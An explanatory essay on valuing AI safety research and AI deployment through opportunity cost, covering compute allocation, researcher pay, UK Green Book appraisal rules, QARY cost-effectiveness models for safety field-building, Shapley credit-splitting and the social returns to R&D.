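# Opportunity cost in valuing AI safety research and the gains from deploying AI

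## What is given up when people and computers work on AI

AI safety research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that more than 100 people from 13 countries helped to draw up, describes the focus of this research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides the work into four areas. In risk assessment, researchers measure how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by testing whether a model could help a criminal mount a cyberattack. In development, they look for safer ways to build a system, such as filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience means preparing for failures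 that still occur, for instance by repairing vulnerable software faster.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harms from AI into malicious use (such as scams and cyberattacks), malfunctions (from unreliable answers to a loss of human control) and systemic risks (such as disruption of job markets).

The same systems also do people a lot of good. Deployment gains are the benefits that people and firms get from AI systems in use. The International AI Safety Report mentions healthcare, scientific research and education as fields where these systems are already useful. For example, AI might help a nurse finish her notes an hour earlier or let a firm answer customers at night.

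Safety research and deployment compete for skilled researchers, money, time and compute (computing capacity for training, studying or running AI models), all of which are scarce. But doubts about whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) are reliable and secure have slowed their adoption, according to the Singapore Consensus, so research that settles those doubts can also increase the gains from deployment.

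The conflict is clearest in the allocation of compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a leading AI laboratory as having three uses for its chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Compute used for safety research can't serve customers or help build a stronger model. In Gan's starting scenario, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. These shares are modelling assumptions, not measurements. If the laboratory takes extra safety compute from customers, they lose services now, whereas taking it from capability research makes everybody wait longer for better models.

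A safety team could use idle chips at almost no loss to anyone, but Gan quotes Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as saying that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it has. Anthropic also calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that it can direct the same capacity to different uses.

Researchers are scarce, and money does not quickly fix the shortage. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has struggled to hire although it has raised substantial funds and advertises salaries of up to $503,000. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, blames a shortage of talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In such a market, a new grant may only move a researcher from one safety team to another.

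Money matters because it buys researchers' time and compute, so an analyst who counts both a project's salaries and its researchers' time as costs counts the same thing twice.

### Opportunity cost, and who bears it

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. The UK government (2026) applies this standard definition in *The Green Book*, its manual for judging public spending, where it tells officials to value goods and services by "the value of the next best alternative use".

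Suppose an electrician spends a Saturday rewiring her sister's kitchen for free, when a customer had offered her $300 for similar work during the same hours. The day costs her $300. She could also have gone hiking, but the value of the hike is not added to the $300 because she could not have done both. Only the best alternative counts. Now suppose she uses a roll of cable that she bought last year. The price she paid is a sunk cost, which should not affect her decision because the money is gone whatever she does on Saturday. But if she could have used the cable on a paid job next week, she will have to buy another roll, and the price of the new roll should be counted. The Green Book applies the same two rules to public bodies, which must leave out what they have already spent but must consider what else they could do with the things they spent it on.

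The size of the loss in paid work depends on whose loss is counted. An accountant who leaves a commercial firm that paid her $80,000 a year for a charity that pays her $50,000 gives up $30,000 a year in salary.

- The charity pays $50,000. That is the figure in its accounts.
- The accountant gives up $30,000 a year in pay. This is her accepted pay cut, the difference between what she could earn elsewhere and the lower pay she takes.
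- Society gives up the work she would have done at the firm, her forgone output. If the firm's clients valued that work at $90,000, then $90,000 is the social cost of her year at the charity.

Social cost is what society as a whole gives up, including losses to people who have nothing to do with the budget. In the Green Book's example of a building project, the public body pays the builders, but the disruption to nearby shops and households does not appear in the public accounts. Each of the accountant's figures is correct for some purpose, so an analyst has to decide what to measure before adding anything up.

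The opportunity cost of hiring a worker includes the output of her old job only if she would otherwise have been working. UK government officials must generally assume that workers leaving other jobs will fill the posts a project creates, unless they have compelling evidence otherwise. This default seems reasonable for AI researchers, because employers compete hard to hire them, but it would be a poor guide in a town with high unemployment.

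Four more terms do most of the remaining work.

A transfer moves money from one party to another without using up any resource, so it cancels out for society. If the charity raised the accountant's salary by $5,000, it would be $5,000 poorer, she would be $5,000 richer, and the country would have as much accounting done as before. The Green Book treats a government loan to a business and its repayment as transfers. The social cost lies in the workers and premises that the business uses, which other firms might have used better.

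A counterfactual is what would have happened without the project being valued. If the commercial firm had been about to close, its clients would have lost the accountant's services anyway, so they lost almost nothing by her move to the charity. British officials have to keep a "business as usual" option throughout every appraisal because a project's effects are the difference between the world with it and the world without it, and nobody can observe the world without it.

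A spillover is a gain or harm to people who take no part in the work or the sale, so the price does not include it. For example, a beekeeper is paid for honey but not for pollinating the neighbour's apple trees.

A reservation wage is the lowest pay at which a person would take a given job. If the accountant would have joined the charity for $45,000 but no less, then $45,000 is her reservation wage there, and the other $5,000 of her salary is a gain to her. A reservation wage depends on the job as well as the person, so she might have demanded $95,000 to do the same work for a tobacco company.

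### Where prices are missing or misleading

For most projects, an analyst can start from market prices and correct them where a market works badly. For a power station, the relevant prices are those of land, engineers' labor and electricity. This method is hard to apply to both the benefits and the costs of AI safety research and AI deployment.

A lower chance of an AI disaster has no market price. A company that finds a way to catch a model deceiving its testers pays the whole cost, but its competitors can copy the method and the public also becomes a little safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way of governing advanced AI, treats this kind of research as essentially a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. It argues that large spillovers and upfront costs probably lead companies to do too little exploratory safety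 research, so public grants remain essential. This is a good reason to think that company spending on safety research understates its value to everyone, though any single project may still not be worth its cost. Governments have the same difficulty putting a monetary value on benefits in other fields, and the Green Book gives national security as an example of a benefit that officials generally cannot express in money.

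Pay is an uncertain guide to what a researcher's time is worth. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives ballpark figures from around $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at leading laboratories. Some of this spread reflects what people will accept, not only what they can do. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cite studies in which industry jobs that let researchers publish their work attracted people at salaries roughly 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that did not allow publishing. A low salary may therefore mean that a researcher likes the job, and it is not a reliable sign that her work has little value elsewhere.

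People can also give up more than salary. Ynetnews' *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears* describes an Anthropic scientist who left before the shares in his pay package vested, or became his to keep. One cannot assume that every nonprofit pays badly, since METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". An analyst has to find out case by case whether a researcher has taken a pay cut and how large it was.

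Some people work on AI safety without pay. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research matches people early in their careers with mentors for three-month AI safety projects (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend). Effective Altruism's *Mentor*, a 2025 notice on a website for people seeking high-impact work, describes the programme as voluntary and part-time, with newcomers working 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors 2 to 10. The site's *Opportunities Board* also carried a call for volunteer mentors for autumn 2026. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, does not count volunteer hours like these.

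GDP also misses much of the value of AI services that people use for free or for a small fee. Economists call the missing amount consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that consumer surplus from AI tools in the United States was $183 billion a year in July 2026, based on how much money users say they would want in return for giving up the tools for a month. Even when a chatbot is free to use, each answer takes up compute that a safety team or another customer could have used.

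### The example project

The following project and its figures are invented. A nonprofit runs an AI safety project for one year. It pays four researchers $150,000 each, and each could earn $400,000 elsewhere. Volunteers give the project 2,000 hours, and a donor provides free compute with a list price of $500,000. The nonprofit spends cash only on payroll.

| What the project uses | What the nonprofit pays | What is known about its value elsewhere |
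|---|---|---|
| Four researchers for a year | $600,000 | Each could earn $400,000 |
| 2,000 volunteer hours | Nothing | No figure |
| Donated compute | Nothing | List price of $500,000 |

The outside salary is in line with real offers. In 2026, OpenAI advertised a safety researcher's post at between $295,000 and $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*.

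The project costs the nonprofit $600,000, but that figure leaves out the volunteers' time and the donated compute, and it values the researchers at well under half of what other employers would pay them. Pricing everything at market rates, however, could overstate what is given up. The donor's chips might have stood idle that year, or they might have had paying customers waiting. The researchers may get something from the work that makes up for part of the lower pay, and their outside salaries may be higher or lower than the value of what they would have produced. Some of the volunteers might have spent those hours on paid work and others on leisure.

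## Choosing what to measure

The example project's value depends on whose gains and losses an analyst counts. Net welfare is all benefits to everyone affected minus all social costs, measured in one unit, usually money.

### Net welfare

As a formula:

Net welfare = B + G − C − H

- B is what the product or result is worth to its users and to third parties, before the users pay anything for it.
- G is what workers and owners gain apart from payments, such as enjoyment of the work or know-how they can use again.
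- C is the value of all the inputs in their next-best use.
- H is harm to anyone, such as pollution or leaked data.

Each term is a difference from the counterfactual, so a benefit that people would have had anyway counts as zero.

Suppose a small firm makes a scheduling tool for dental clinics. In one year the tool is worth $500,000 to the clinics, which pay $300,000 for it. Its reminders save patients time worth $15,000, but a leak of their phone numbers does them $5,000 of harm. The firm pays two engineers a total of $240,000. At their old company they earned a total of $220,000 and produced work worth $260,000. They also like the new job better, which they value at $10,000. The firm rents servers for $20,000, which is what they were worth to another customer.

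B is $515,000, G is $10,000, C is $280,000 and H is $5,000, so net welfare is $240,000. Adding up each party's gains and losses for the same year, including every payment, gives the same total.

| Party | How the figure arises | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | $500,000 of value, less $300,000 paid | +$200,000 |
| The firm | $300,000 received, less $240,000 in pay and $20,000 for servers | +$40,000 |
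| Engineers | $20,000 more pay, and a job they like better | +$30,000 |
| Old company and its customers | $260,000 of work lost, $220,000 of pay saved | −$40,000 |
| Patients | $15,000 of time saved, less $5,000 of harm | +$10,000 |
| Total | | +$240,000 |

Because payments cancel, an analyst can count them for every party or for none, but mixing the two methods gives the wrong total. For example, adding the firm's $40,000 profit to the tool's full $500,000 value to the clinics counts the profit twice, since it comes out of what the clinics pay.

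### The official British version

The UK government uses nearly the same sum, which it calls net present social value. Officials value each input by its next-best use and leave out sunk costs. They also generally correct prices that a monopoly or spillover distorts, and remove taxes and subsidies from market prices because these are transfers.

They also leave out effects on GDP, because most projects are too small to change national output noticeably and officials generally can't make credible estimates of how output would differ between options. They don't count the further spending that follows when a project pays its workers, such as restaurant meals bought by researchers on a safety grant, because almost any public spending has that effect, whether or not it is useful.

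Officials may either omit a transfer or enter it as a cost to the payer and an equal benefit to the recipient. The difference between benefits and costs is the same either way, but the ratio changes. If an option has benefits of £300 and costs of £200, the ratio is 1.5. Adding a £600 transfer to both sides makes it £900 to £800, or 1.125, although this change in accounting makes nobody better or worse off.

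Discounting can greatly reduce the estimated value of research that may pay off late. Under the Green Book, officials remove inflation and then reduce benefits and costs by 3.5 percent for each of the first 30 years of delay, or by 1.5 percent for effects on life and health. A benefit worth £1,000 that arrives in 30 years counts as about £356 at the standard rate and about £640 at the health rate. Classing the prevention of an AI accident as saving lives rather than protecting property can therefore nearly double its estimated value.

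A pound is also worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. Officials can weight a gain by the ratio of the national median income to the median income of the group that receives it, raised to the power of 1.3. For a group on half the national median, each pound counts as about £2.46. Officials who do this have to show the unweighted figure too.

Unlike net welfare as defined above, the British sum covers only effects on UK residents, with an exception for foreign aid. If a method made AI systems safer everywhere, officials would count only its effect on people in Britain, who make up less than 1 percent of the world's population. That rule may suit a road, but it leaves out almost all of the benefit of reducing a risk that crosses borders.

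When the main benefit has no price, officials switch to cost-effectiveness analysis. They express only the costs in money and compare them with what each option achieves, measured in another unit or described in words. They usually assess defence projects this way, and the method would suit safety research too. Officials can also calculate how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth for an option to break even, then judge whether that value is likely.

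None of these measures is enough to make a decision by itself. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that public bodies still put too much weight on benefit-cost ratios, and it rejected the idea that the method is a test to pass or a formula for decisions. The 2026 edition of the Green Book tells officials not to reject a project because its ratio falls below some threshold. They may use the ratio and similar measures to compare options with the same objective, but not to rank projects with different objectives. A high ratio for a road bypass is therefore not a reason to reject an AI safety laboratory.

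### Gross benefit

Gross benefit is B alone, the good an activity produces before subtracting what went into it. It is often the easiest measure to find, and sometimes it is enough. A university choosing between two visiting lecturers who charge the same fee and need the same room only needs to ask which lecture students will learn more from. Gross benefit also shows how much would be at stake if something disappeared. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's estimate of what AI tools are worth to Americans is close to gross benefit, since it subtracts what users pay but not the value the chips and engineers would have in other uses.

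A gross figure doesn't show that an activity was worth its cost, or even that it caused the benefit. AI Safety Camp, for example, places newcomers in small research teams under a mentor for a few weeks. In an assessment published in January 2024, Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 people from three of the camps. Of these, 48 had published something on AI or AI safety, but only 21 had first done so after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or related fields, Holton and Yagudin were left with 8 whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

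So the gross count is six times the counterfactual one, and even the figure of 8 rests on judgement. In the accompanying survey, 4 of the 24 respondents believed the camp had been pivotal. That is 17 percent of respondents, but 1.6 percent of all 249 participants if it was pivotal for nobody else. The assessors settled on 5 to 10 percent. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and the directors of the assessors' firm, Arb Research, were former participants, as the assessment discloses.

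### Results per dollar of the funder's money

A foundation with $2 million to give away can choose where that money goes but not what other people do with their time and money, so it has good reason to ask which project does the most per dollar of its grant. The weakness of this measure is that a project can look excellent because other people are paying for it.

The UK government has a version that deals with this, called return on public sector cost. It subtracts the costs that fall outside the public sector from the benefits, then divides by public money. Suppose a training scheme has benefits of £10 million and costs the government £2 million, while employers lose £3 million by releasing their staff. Benefits per public pound come to 5, but the return on public sector cost is (10 − 3) ÷ 2, or 3.5. Subtracting 1 gives 2.5, which is the scheme's net welfare of £5 million divided by the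 £2 million of public money. A funder who ranks projects this way chooses those that add the most net welfare per pound of a fixed budget, which is hard to fault. Ranking them without subtracting the outside costs doesn't guarantee that result.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models that estimate results per funder dollar for programmes that bring people into AI safety research. The programmes included a fellowship for high-school students, a summer course, a university student group, research stipends for undergraduates, and events for professionals at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

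The unit of benefit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of research, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field who is at the peak of their productivity. The work has to happen now, and its topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The modellers adjusted every other kind of research year up or down from there:

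- A professor's year counted as 10 scientist years, and a PhD student's or engineer's year as a tenth of one.
- Ability above or below the field's average raised or lowered the figure in proportion.
- Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counted 10 times as much as adversarial robustness. Topics that the Center considered of little use for safety could count as zero.
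- Years early in a career counted for less, as did years by which the person might have left AI.
- Each year of delay reduced the value of the research by 20 percent.

For one participant, the calculation is

QARYs = S × A × ∫ (h × r × p × d × q) dt, from year 0 to year 60

where S is the weight for the type of researcher and A is ability. Inside the integral, h is research time, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity relative to the person's peak, d the discount for delay and q the probability of still working in AI. The modellers worked this out once for a world with the programme and once for a world without it, multiplied the difference by the number of participants, and divided by the programme's cost in millions of dollars.

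Their simplest illustration sets most of the adjustments to 1. A programme spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates, who graduate in two years and could then do research for 58 years. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist, so each yields 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. Without the programme they would have worked on topics with a relevance of zero, so the benefit is the full 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

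The adjustments greatly changed the estimates for real programmes. Undergraduate stipends, for example, started at 560 QARYs per $1 million. The estimate rose to 2,600 when the modellers allowed for the jobs the students might get, and to 18,000 when they added weights for ability and relevance. It then fell to 340, mainly because most of the research lay years in the future.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
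|---|---|---|---|
| High-school fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: a very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
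| For comparison: a very able PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The costs in the second column are the programmes' budgets, which cover staff time, stipends, prizes, events and advertising. Apart from any stipend or prize, the modellers left out the value of the participants' own time, and they also left out the decades of salaries that somebody would later have to pay them. In the prize competition, they even counted the contestants' hours as a benefit, in the form of research gained. The comparison with a world without the programme doesn't fix this, because it subtracts only the safety value of what people would otherwise have done. If a scientist leaves a cancer drug project for trojan research, the calculation counts no loss when the drug project has a relevance of zero.

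This affects the results in the table. The modellers found that the professional programmes beat paying a researcher directly mainly because they cost less per participant. The social event cost about $15 a head, while the scientist cost $500,000. Suppose that 300 people each gave the social event two hours and that an hour of their time was worth $100. The event would then cost about $65,000 instead of $5,200, and the result would drop from 29,000 QARYs per $1 million to about 2,300. The event might still be cost-effective, but its lead over the other programmes would also depend on what their participants gave up.

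One critic who worked through the models' code was surprised that a single evening could add about half a research year per attendee. Others could not tell which inputs came from evidence and which from intuition. The modellers had already called most of the assumptions first guesses, many of them formed after a short moment of thought, and said they had leaned towards optimism where they knew least about outside programmes. (British officials, by contrast, must raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates to offset the usual optimism.) The relevance weights are the weakest point, because two plausible views of which topics matter can change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000. The unit also gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so it can't compare a research stipend with a campaign for better laws.

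The 20 percent discount greatly affects any comparison between students and professionals. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now, which is roughly when a current third-year university student would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research will become 20 percent more valuable each year, because better models will be available to study, would value one year today at less than a quarter of a year then.

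Others have adopted the idea behind the QARY more than the unit itself. Holton and Yagudin counted new researchers without adjusting for quality. They estimated that the camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field, again including only the organisers' spending. A rough conversion in an online discussion gave 333 QARYs per $1 million for the camp, or about 75 after applying the 20 percent discount and leaving out participants who would become engineers. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch built a similar measure for YouTube channels about AI safety, which multiplies viewing time by the quality of the audience, the accuracy of the message and its fit with safety goals. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts the three quality factors but argues that viewing time is the wrong thing to multiply if the aim is to get people to act. The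 same objection applies to research years, which are an input that may not improve safety.

### The participant's own gains and losses

Suppose a graduate is considering a weekend course in AI safety that would take 100 hours. She values her free time at $25 an hour, so the time is worth $2,500 to her. She expects to enjoy the course and to learn things worth $1,000 to her. She also thinks it would raise her chance of getting a research job by 10 percentage points, and that the job would be worth $20,000 more to her than her alternative, which adds $2,000 in expected value. Her expected net gain from taking the course is therefore $500.

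Only the student can calculate her own net benefit, because only she knows what her weekends are worth to her and how much she wants the job. Her net benefit also predicts behaviour better than net welfare does, since a course that is good for the world but bad for its students will soon have no one enrolled. In Holton and Yagudin's survey, about 30 percent of the 23 former camp participants who answered a question about their careers believed the camp had helped greatly. The share among all participants could be quite different, because people who reply to such surveys tend to be the very pleased and the very displeased.

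Her calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else, including other applicants as well as the people safer AI would protect. If the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good applicant, her better chance of getting the job reduces that applicant's chance. Her $2,000 gain is then matched by the other applicant's loss, and the course leaves society with a net loss of $1,500. An organiser who adds up all the students' career benefits without accounting for the people they displaced will overstate what the course achieved.

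### Splitting credit among joint contributors

Most safety projects have several contributors, and each may be able to claim truthfully that the project would have failed without them. Suppose a donor pays for computing time and an engineer uses it to find a flaw in a model. The finding is worth $100,000, and neither could have produced anything alone. If we value each contribution by what would be lost without it, the donor's and the engineer's are each worth $100,000, which adds up to twice the value of the finding.

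Something similar happens when training programmes are valued. Holton and Yagudin point out that if a training camp brings in a researcher whose salary a government or company later pays, the camp's funder gets the research for free. But the government could also credit the research to its own spending.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a joint result so that the shares add up to the whole. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when contributors arrive one at a time, averaged over every possible order of arrival. Whichever of the donor and the engineer arrives first adds nothing, and the other then adds $100,000, so each gets the average, $50,000.

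The shares become unequal when one person could do more alone. Suppose the engineer could have found a smaller flaw, worth $40,000, on his own laptop.

| Order of arrival | Donor adds | Engineer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Donor, then engineer | $0 | $100,000 |
| Engineer, then donor | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $30,000 | $70,000 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that always divides exactly the total, treats interchangeable contributors alike, gives nothing to someone who adds nothing, and gives consistent answers when separate projects are combined. These properties are strong reasons to use it to divide a prize after the event, or when two foundations want to report their joint work without both claiming all of it.

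Shared credit is a riskier guide to what to do next. In the earlier case, where neither the donor nor the engineer can work alone, suppose the computing time costs the donor $60,000 and the engineer's time is worth $20,000 elsewhere. The project costs $80,000 and produces $100,000, so it should go ahead. Yet a donor who compares her $50,000 share of the benefit with her $60,000 cost will refuse. Her mistake is to split the benefit but not the costs. If they split the $20,000 net gain instead, each is credited with $10,000 and the donor agrees.

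Claiming full credit can mislead in the opposite direction. If the engineer's time were worth $70,000 elsewhere, the project would cost $130,000 in total, but each contributor would compare the full $100,000 benefit with only their own smaller cost. Both would go ahead, and society would lose $30,000. Net welfare avoids both errors because it subtracts the cost of everyone's inputs.

The Shapley value is hard to estimate in practice because it depends on what each possible group of contributors would have achieved without the others, which nobody observes. Two contributors form three possible groups, and ten form 1,023.

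### Which measure suits whom

| Who is deciding | Measure to start from | What to add to it |
|---|---|---|
| A funder with a fixed budget | Results per dollar of its own money | Subtract costs that fall on other people before dividing |
| A government | Net welfare, or cost-effectiveness where the benefit has no price | Effects on people abroad when the risk is global |
| An AI laboratory | Net benefit per unit of compute, its scarcest input | Gains and harms to people who are not its customers |
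| An individual | Their own gains and losses | Net welfare, when choosing between jobs they could be happy in |

Contributors who need to divide credit for finished work can use the Shapley value alongside any of these measures. Gross benefit is suitable for questions about size and for choosing between options that use up the same resources.

Net welfare is the right measure for the example project because two of its three inputs cost the nonprofit nothing, so a calculation per funder dollar would leave them out. C consists of the researchers' forgone output, the volunteers' hours and the compute, each at its value elsewhere. The $600,000 payroll is a transfer to the researchers and does not enter the sum, although the nonprofit's donors will want to see it. G includes whatever the researchers and volunteers get out of the work. B is the value of whatever the project does to make AI safer,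 and it is the only term for which the project's facts include no figure.

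## Pricing paid researchers

To value a researcher's forgone output, an analyst identifies her next-best job, asks who would do that work if she didn't, and values whatever would go undone.

Suppose a university wants to hire an engineer who detects payment fraud for a bank and would otherwise stay there. When she leaves, the bank moves a colleague over from its mobile app and postpones the app's redesign. Customers still have protection against fraud, but they wait longer for the redesign and are exposed to any fraud that she would have caught and her colleague misses.

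A researcher's next-best job is the one she would otherwise have taken, which isn't always the best-paid one open to her. If she would have stayed at her university, she gives up university work, however much companies offer her. If nobody knows where she would have gone, the analyst can weight each possible job by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of a $2 million job and a 90% chance of a $300,000 job give an expected outside salary of $470,000.

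For AI researchers, the alternative is increasingly a job at a large company. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer science researchers and found a major shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers through American employment records. They found that the top 1 percent of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. For researchers at that level, the estimated opportunity cost depends heavily on whether the analyst uses a university or a company as the alternative.

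### When pay is a good price

Analysts can rarely observe a researcher's output directly, so they usually start from her pay. An employer gains from hiring until the next person's work would bring in no more than she costs, so the last person it hires brings in about as much as she costs. If it paid her much less than her work brings in, a rival would hire her away. The argument works best where many employers compete for similar people, as they do for web developers in a big city. Where a worker has few other employers to go to, her pay can fall well below the value of her work.

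The UK government tells its officials to start with market wages and count the full cost of employing someone, including salary, pension contributions, allowances, other benefits and national insurance (a payroll tax). If a bank pays an engineer a $100,000 salary and spends another $18,000 on her pension and payroll taxes, a year of her work costs the bank $118,000. She might take home only $75,000 after tax, but the bank would not spend $118,000 on work it valued at $75,000.

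Officials generally strip taxes out of market prices, but they leave in the tax and national insurance deducted from a worker's gross pay because they consider these part of the value she produces. They treat redundancy payments, however, as transfers.

The British rules also simplify the question of who does the work that a new recruit leaves behind. Officials normally assume that a new post takes someone from another job, and the organisation's chief economist has to sign off any exception. Moving a worker therefore adds only the difference between her new output and her old one. A scheme that moves a technician from work worth £30,000 a year to work worth £45,000 adds £15,000 a year.

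### Who takes the empty post

An AI laboratory that loses a researcher will usually hire another, so her departure might seem to make little difference. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, made a similar argument about charity jobs. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world and save ten lives a week. Such jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turns the post down, somebody slightly less efficient will take it and save nine. By accepting it, she saves one additional life a week. MacAskill guessed that, for a typical graduate in a charity job, half of the benefit would have happened anyway.

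The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had made replaceability one of its key ideas, but later gave it less weight. *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) raises three difficulties with the idea. The employer may find nobody else at that salary. The best candidate may be far better than the runner-up, and employers often report that hiring is hard. And if the best candidate takes the job, the runner-up is free to do something useful elsewhere. The article advised job seekers to ask employers what they would do if they couldn't make the hire. It also apologised for having perhaps put people off valuable jobs.

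The runner-up's other work matters most for measuring cost, because a replacement also has to leave other work. Suppose a researcher leaves an AI laboratory for a safety nonprofit. The laboratory replaces her with a university researcher, the university replaces him with a programmer from a software firm, and the software firm leaves its post empty.

| Employer | Value of the work before | Value of the work after | Loss |
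|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $400,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| University | $200,000 | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| Software firm | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Total | $720,000 | $530,000 | $190,000 |

If the laboratory was paying her $400,000, her pay is more than twice what society loses. But the table doesn't explain why the laboratory hadn't already hired the university researcher, whose work was worth $350,000 there and only $200,000 at the university. A laboratory that was free to expand would have kept hiring until the next recruit's work was worth no more there than in his old job. In that case his move would cost the university $350,000, and the total loss would be $400,000. Pay is therefore a good price when employers can add posts freely, and too high a price when something limits the number of posts.

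At AI laboratories that limit may be compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring a second very good researcher barely helps, because both would find mostly the same two insights. If the star leaves and a very good researcher takes over, the laboratory loses one insight out of three.

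Anyone who allows for replacement in the old job should also allow for it in the new one. Suppose a safety nonprofit has one post and two candidates, Ana and Ben. Ana's safety work would be worth $700,000 a year and Ben's $600,000. In other work, Ana would produce $400,000 a year and Ben $350,000. Hiring Ana instead of Ben adds $100,000 of safety work and costs $50,000 of other work, because society loses hers but keeps his, so the net gain is $50,000. An analyst who credits Ana with only the extra $100,000 but charges her whole $400,000 against it will wrongly find a loss of $300,000.

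People make the same mistake about harm when they reason that a harmful job does no damage because somebody else would take it. 80,000 Hours criticised this reasoning. If the replacement would do half as much harm, the job holder still causes the other half. The article adds that most moral theories that don't judge acts only by their results forbid harming a person even if someone else would harm them anyway.

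### What the outside employer cannot charge for

Researchers' pay leaves out spillovers, such as the gains to other firms that copy or build on an idea, so it undervalues most research.

The size of the underestimate is uncertain. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports estimates of £5 to £20 of social value for each £1 spent on research and development, but finds little consensus on the size of the benefits. It describes a study of small firms that received research grants from the US Department of Energy. For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other firms and inventors produced three more, and the recipients captured only 25 to 50 percent of the value of the resulting technology. If an outside employer's share was similar, the researcher's work would be worth two to four times what the employer gained from it.

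Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, took the whole economy at once. They compared the actual growth of income per person with an imagined world in which spending on innovation stops and living standards stay flat, then set the difference against what innovation cost. In its simplest form the calculation is

benefit per dollar of R&D = (g ÷ x) ÷ r

where g is the yearly growth of income per person, x is the share of national income spent on R&D, and r is the discount rate. Suppose a country spends 2.7 percent of its income on R&D and grows by 1.8 percent a year, which is roughly the American record. Each dollar then raises output by about 67 cents a year from then on. At a discount rate of 5 percent, this permanent gain is worth about $13.30 today. That is also their baseline estimate, and it rises above $20 when they include better health and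 gains abroad.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, compare estimates of the yearly return to R&D before adjusting for knowledge going out of date. On this measure, the Jones and Summers figure is 67 percent for all American R&D, and an earlier study found 55 percent for private R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate 140 to 210 percent for public research outside defence, but could not tell whether defence research had a positive effect. They searched the legislative history of the main American research agencies for budget changes unrelated to the state of the economy, then measured how productivity changed afterwards. They warn that the comparison is rough because the studies use different methods, and that averages over 75 years may not predict future returns well.

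Multiplying a researcher's pay by 13.3 would be a mistake. At that rate, the example project's four researchers would cost society about $21 million. The multiple is an average over all R&D, and one more researcher may add less than the average. It is also calculated as if R&D caused all the growth in living standards, although better schools and management probably helped. Safety research is itself R&D, so an analyst who applies a large multiple to the work researchers leave may need to apply one to the work they join. The comparison would then depend on the difference between the two multiples.

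Openness affects that difference. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest secrecy as one reason why defence research raises productivity less, since classified results spread slowly. Leading AI companies also keep many results secret, and Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. So a job at such a company probably has smaller spillovers, relative to its pay, than a job at a public university. If a university post pays $150,000 and creates $300,000 in spillovers, its output is worth $450,000. That is more than the $440,000 from a company post that pays $400,000 and creates $40,000 in spillovers.

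The analyst also has to decide whose gains to include. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the return to American public research outside defence is about twice as large worldwide as within the United States. A valuation that counts the worldwide benefit of safer AI should therefore also count the worldwide loss from the research that safety work displaces.

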